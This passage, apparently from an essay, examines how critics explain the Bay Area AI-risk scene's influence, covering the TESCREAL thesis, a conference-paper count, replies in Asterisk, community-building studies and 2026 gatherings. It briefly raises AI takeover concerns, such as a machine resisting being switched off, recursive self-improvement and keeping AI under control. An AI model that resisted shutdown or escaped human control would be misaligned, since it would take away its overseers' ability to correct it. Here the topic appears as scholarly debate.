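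Karnofsky still distrusted untested theory and arguments that rest on tiny probabilities. After leaving OpenAI's board in 2021, he worked on ways to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, and on commitments by companies to hold back a system if the tests found them. In 2025 he joined Anthropic, which sells the kind of agents he had once hoped developers could put off building until they had learned more from tools.

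## How scholars and critics explain the scene's influence

Karnofsky was one of many people who took the scene's ideas into richer and more powerful organisations. Some critics attribute this spread to a shared ideology, others to a close-knit research community or a religious movement. A sceptic could argue that the scene gets credit for things that would have happened without it.

### The TESCREAL thesis

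The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that seven overlapping views drive the race to build AGI. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for these views: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect the Singularity to create a far better world. Cosmists such as Goertzel want people to merge with their technology and spread through space. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can. Longtermists hold that the effects of present actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

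In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, 2023), Torres compares the seven TESCREAL views to suburbs that have grown until nobody can find the borders between them. Each view grew out of earlier ones, and often the same people shaped several. Gebru and Torres published the full argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Jaiswal explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) that they drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money and connections between organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

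Eugenics is the attempt to improve humanity through heredity. Its first wave started with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, and its supporters encouraged people with traits they admired to have more children and tried to stop people they considered unfit from having any. The second wave began in the 1990s, when biotechnology made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in this second wave and treat it as the root of the other TESCREAL ideologies. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, racism, sexism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists are still widespread in the movement to build AGI.

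Transhumanism has real roots in eugenics. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. But an idea's origins are weak evidence of what its holders want sixty years later, and someone can want a treatment for ageing without wishing to decide who has children. Torres has better evidence in a passage by Bostrom on existential risks. Like first-wave eugenicists, Bostrom feared that if intellectually talented people kept having fewer children, humanity might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species".

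Torres also found an old message in which Bostrom claimed on the Extropians list that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom (2023) apologised, and an Oxford University investigation concluded that August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Torres objects that Bostrom never withdrew the claim about intelligence. Neither one message nor an investigation of one man can establish how common such views were on the list.

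The boldest part of the thesis is that without these ideologies, "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right ...", as Torres told Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Torres said the profit motive fully explains what oil companies do but at most half of what AI companies do. Torres's main example is DeepMind, and Torres says its founders Hassabis and Legg both had a long history in the movement. This is true of Legg, but Hassabis found the Singularity "a bit Californian" even while he was looking for money at the summit.

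Gebru and Torres also give a good reason for caution that does not depend on the history connecting eugenics to transhumanism. Engineers can test a program that diagnoses one disease by running it on patients with and without that disease. Nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, so Gebru and Torres think people should build systems with a definite purpose.

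Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) makes a related case with less emphasis on eugenics. In a favourable review, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Farrell (2025) describes the book's target as an "ideology of technological salvation", whose adherents think that once AI has the right goals, technology will take care of everything else. Becker mainly objects that they imagine a future with unlimited time, energy and resources, and so avoid the hard political choices that limits impose. He considers the ideology "sprawling and ill defined", so his criticism does not require its adherents to agree on much.

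### A count of 69,290 papers

*Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, builds on Gebru and Torres and checks part of their account against published research. Its central claim is that AI safety protects a narrow idea of the human being, so that harm to Black people counts as "bias" while loss of control over AI counts as catastrophe. Silva and Oduro analysed 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025, using language models to sort them by title and abstract.

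Safety research rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the papers, or from about 35 to about 1,290 papers a year. Only 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harms that directly affect society, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

The definitions account for part of this gap. The models gave every paper one main label, and the label for research on discrimination was "ethics". A paper on racist errors in a chatbot would normally count as ethics, even if its authors considered it safety work.

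Race is also a rare subject in the rest of the field. The study found 254 papers that focused on it, 55 percent of them at three small ethics conferences. The other seven conferences had about 114 among roughly 67,600 papers, or one in 600. Most of those 67,600 papers have nothing to do with AI safety. The neglect is real, but it is common across machine learning, so it is poor evidence for a cause specific to one movement. A better test would compare safety papers with other technical papers on similar systems.

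### The reply in Asterisk

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan grants that the label refers to something real. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely, whereas the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread among the stars. An outsider would notice these shared assumptions before the disagreement, much as a medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would first notice that both believed in elections.

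Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share these premises as if they shared everything else. An effective altruist may fear AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Torres's definitions encourage the confusion. In the Truthdig article, Torres first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the seven views, and later as anyone linked to more than one. The second definition includes a student who goes to Less Wrong meetups and buys malaria nets on effective altruists' advice, even if she expects little from AI. James Hughes, who had warned the 2007 summit about AGI, and Eli Sennesh went further than Brennan and called the thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory about incompatible views.

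Brennan also argues that Torres and the longtermists disagree mostly about facts. If AI has a 10 percent chance of killing all eight billion people now alive, the expected loss is 800 million lives, which is alarming even without longtermism. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected loss is eight lives, and the danger could be a priority only if enormous numbers of future people are counted. Torres concentrates on arguments that start from tiny chances. Brennan replies that hardly anyone acts on them, since people who worry about AI generally expect it soon. This is a fair description of the leading figures but slightly too general, because Karnofsky kept meeting supporters of the institute who did reason from tiny chances.

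The essay is weaker towards the end. Brennan spends a long time on Torres's opposition to economic growth, which is irrelevant to whether the label fits anyone in Silicon Valley, and then says the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. That contradicts the earlier, better point about facts.

### A community outside the universities

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed often noticed the same close-knit group of people at AI events. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began giving large sums to people like them through his FTX Future Fund, and Ahmed wanted to know what effect the money would have. She and her colleagues at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, published their answer in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They call the field an "epistemic community", a group with shared values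 and its own methods of producing knowledge.

Researchers studying how the community keeps itself going examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. To show how these fit together, they imagined a computer science student who joins a campus group and reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. She finds the forums, decides to work on the dangers of AI and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she uses the same forums to read papers on making such models safer. Each step leads easily to the next, and she never has to accept seven philosophies.

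The main finding is that community-building and research reinforce each other. Members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, where they can influence the debate about AI. Ahmed told Hendrix that some professors used Future Fund grants to skip a semester's teaching, and saw the money as an ordinary research grant. People wearing effective altruist merchandise told her that they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community.

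The account by Ahmed and her colleagues covers cases that a shared ideology does not easily explain, such as the professors. It also fits the Singularity Institute's fellows, who shared meals and a house before most of them had produced any research. But Ahmed and her colleagues studied a field that already had rich donors and career advisers, so their account explains how the community grew better than it explains how a few people in a rented house first became influential.

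Ahmed had asked her co-authors why the study would be worth doing if the whole community dissolved within a year. By 2024, after the bankruptcy of Bankman-Fried, one of the community's donors, she found it bigger than ever. It evidently did not depend on his money, though other donors, including Open Philanthropy, were still funding it.

AI safety researchers share forums, methods and funders, as particle physicists do. This is not a fault in itself, but outsiders may fail to catch the group's mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that AI safety researchers escaped academia's baggage by building their own institutions, but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Silva's conference figures indicate that the isolation has lessened since 2020. The change may be smaller than they indicate, because the safety label also covers work on securing chatbots, whose authors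 may never have read Less Wrong.

Farrell, a political scientist, thinks the community's ideas reached the White House. Farrell concludes from off-the-record conversations that prominent officials under President Biden expected something loosely like Vinge's Singularity, and that this was their main reason for keeping the most advanced chips from China. Readers cannot check these conversations, and a government could want to deny a rival advanced chips for ordinary military reasons.

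### The scene as a religion

People called the movement a religion long before the term TESCREAL appeared. Horgan wrote of an "apocalyptic cult" in 2009, and Singler later found religious patterns in the reaction to Roko's post. Torres gives a longer list of parallels in Truthdig. In Torres's account, transhumanists hope to live forever, or to be resurrected through cryonics if they die too soon. They expect a superintelligence to be either a god that creates paradise or a demon, and they believe they are saving the world. Muehlhauser once wrote that mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers would have to save it.

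Farrell prefers a comparison with alchemy. Renaissance alchemists promised endless wealth and eternal life, and Emperor Rudolf II squandered his realm's money on them. Farrell also cites Max Weber's theory that fear of damnation drove Calvinists to work hard and accumulate capital, which helped create the modern economy. Similarly, hopes of immortality may have led people to pay for AI models that would otherwise have looked too speculative, though Farrell leaves open whether they did.

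Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in that. A more basic objection is that the religious comparison has no bearing on whether a machine would resist being switched off or how fast it could improve itself. An astronomer who found an asteroid on course for Earth would also announce a date, a catastrophe and a small hope of deliverance, and might well attract devoted followers, but people would still need to check the orbit.

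Critics who want to know whether the danger is real have to examine the arguments, which they can do without deciding whether the scene resembled a religion. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) reviewed the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk and concluded that researchers and regulators should pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how people and institutions actually use AI.

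The comparison does have a limited use. A belief that offers hope, friends and a sense of importance attracts people whether or not it is true, so the number of people who hold it is weaker evidence of its truth than it looks. This also applies to comfortable beliefs, such as an engineer's confidence that his well-paid work is harmless.

The religious explanation has mixed support as an account of how the movement behaved. It fits the fact that the movement carried on after forecasters such as Voss and Goertzel wrongly predicted transformation within about ten years. But the movement's most prominent thinker publicly abandoned his first doctrine, that any superintelligence would be good, and most respondents to the 2011 and 2012 reader surveys did not rank AI as the most likely catastrophe.

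### The case for a small part

The central ideas are older than the scene. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the "dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines became more capable. The founders of AI research already had the goal of AGI in the 1950s, when they hoped to reproduce human intelligence in general.

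Most of the technology also came from elsewhere. According to Transformer, neuroscientists, psychologists and theoreticians introduced the first artificial neural networks. University researchers also formalised reinforcement learning and backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection in a network contributed to an error so that the connections can be adjusted. None of this required the Sequences. When OpenAI made the breakthrough that led to its GPT models in 2018, training a language model took only a handful of graphics chips, so a university laboratory could have made the breakthrough first.

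Farrell describes OpenAI's founders as rationalists and longtermists who thought the Singularity was near. That is too sweeping to fit everyone involved, but such people did help to set the company's aim. Most AI researchers around 2000 worked on specialised systems. The scene did not invent the older and more ambitious goal of general AI or supply the mathematics, but it made a real contribution by helping to keep that goal alive while it was unfashionable.

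Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, a year before the first summit and four years before Less Wrong, which also suggests that the Bay Area scene played a small part. Farrell traces effective altruism to utilitarian philosophy, whereas Torres describes it as what happens when rationalists turn to ethics. Farrell's account fits the early dates better, because Karnofsky and a colleague started GiveWell in 2007, two years before Less Wrong.

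But Oxford and the Bay Area were never really separate. Bostrom belonged to the Extropians list, spoke at the first summit and was an early contributor to Overcoming Bias. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how Less Wrong's users discuss AI risk, credits the theory behind today's "alignment problem" to work by Yudkowsky in 2001, Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. All three had spoken at the Singularity Summit by 2007. (A study of Less Wrong is naturally inclined to credit Less Wrong's founder, but the other two names are hard to dispute.)

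### What evidence would separate the explanations

A study of newcomers could help show whether ideology or community matters more. If ideology does, people who already hope for immortality and space colonies should be the most likely to join and stay. If community does, many should come for friends, jobs or grants and adopt its beliefs later. The early Less Wrong surveys cannot answer this question because they did not follow the same people from year to year. Researchers could ask members of student groups what they believe when they join and again two years later.

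Another test would be to compare researchers who narrowly won AI safety grants with those who narrowly missed them. If the two groups were similar beforehand but only the winners went on to write about catastrophic risk, funding would be changing what people study. If both groups did, donors would mostly be supporting people who had already decided to study that risk.

Torres's claim that nobody would be discussing AGI without these ideologies is harder to test. Finding a company that pursued AGI without ties to the scene would not necessarily refute it, because any company founded after DeepMind and OpenAI became famous could have copied their goal. That includes DeepSeek, a Chinese company Farrell mentions, which built successful models despite American restrictions on chips. The private papers of people who chose that goal before 2010 would be better evidence, if historians could use them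 to show where those people got it.

What people do when they turn out to be wrong is useful evidence for judging the religious explanation. It would fit well if they only moved the predicted date and kept every other opinion, but changes to their research, donations or advice would count against it.

### What lasted

The scene's legacy is easiest to trace through careers. Legg, Olah and Christiano all took part in the scene's events or arguments before going on to DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI respectively. Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with Olah and others, had helped Karnofsky with his mathematics. Tallinn, who donated to the institute in 2010, later helped to start a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The scene brought such people together early, but some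 of them would probably have worked on AI anyway.

People also still meet in Berkeley to argue about what smarter machines will do, and the arguments would be familiar to Hanson and Yudkowsky. On 6 June 2026, at LessOnline, a conference for the circle around Less Wrong, Shapira defended the claims that "godlike" AI is coming soon, that its makers will fail to give it good goals, and that even well-behaved superintelligences would end in disaster. Challengers took the stage one at a time, and half the audience could remove a challenger by raising flags, according to the transcript (Shapira 2026). One argued that training such an AI might take more electricity than Earth can supply. Shapira replied that a human brain runs on 20 watts. Another expected physical limits on building computers to prevent anything godlike within ten years, but was less sure about twenty because of recursive self-improvement.

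The Curve, held in Berkeley in autumn 2026, drew a few hundred people, about as many as the whole scene had in 2010, but the attendees now included executives from AI laboratories, politicians, funders and journalists. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, describes a friendly event with underlying fear "bordering on panic". At the 2009 Singularity Summit, far more of the audience feared that the Singularity would take too long than feared that robots would kill everyone.

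One panel at The Curve discussed how to stop recursive self-improvement, and Congressman Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley, called for a temporary ban on it. A speaker quoted Good's remark that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, then reminded the audience of Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. An employee of a major laboratory told Pariser that every company had a plan for the next 14 months and nobody had a reasonable one after that.

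Veterans of the scene still disagree about what to do. In August 2026 Vassar, the institute's former president, told Shapira that he saw a noticeable chance of no humans being left by 2050, and that people would very probably have lost any meaningful control over decisions by then. Yet he called those who campaign for a pause "bad people", and said he objected to them more than to the idea. If a shared ideology determined its members' politics, Vassar should support the campaigners. Critics who see the scene as a religion may see this disagreement as a schism, but political parties and philosophy departments split in much the same way.

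Vassar also claimed that nobody who calls for international cooperation on AI really believes it makes humanity more likely to survive. That would include Yudkowsky, who has supported a treaty against building such systems even at the risk of nuclear war. It would be strange for him to take that position in public if he expected it to do no good.
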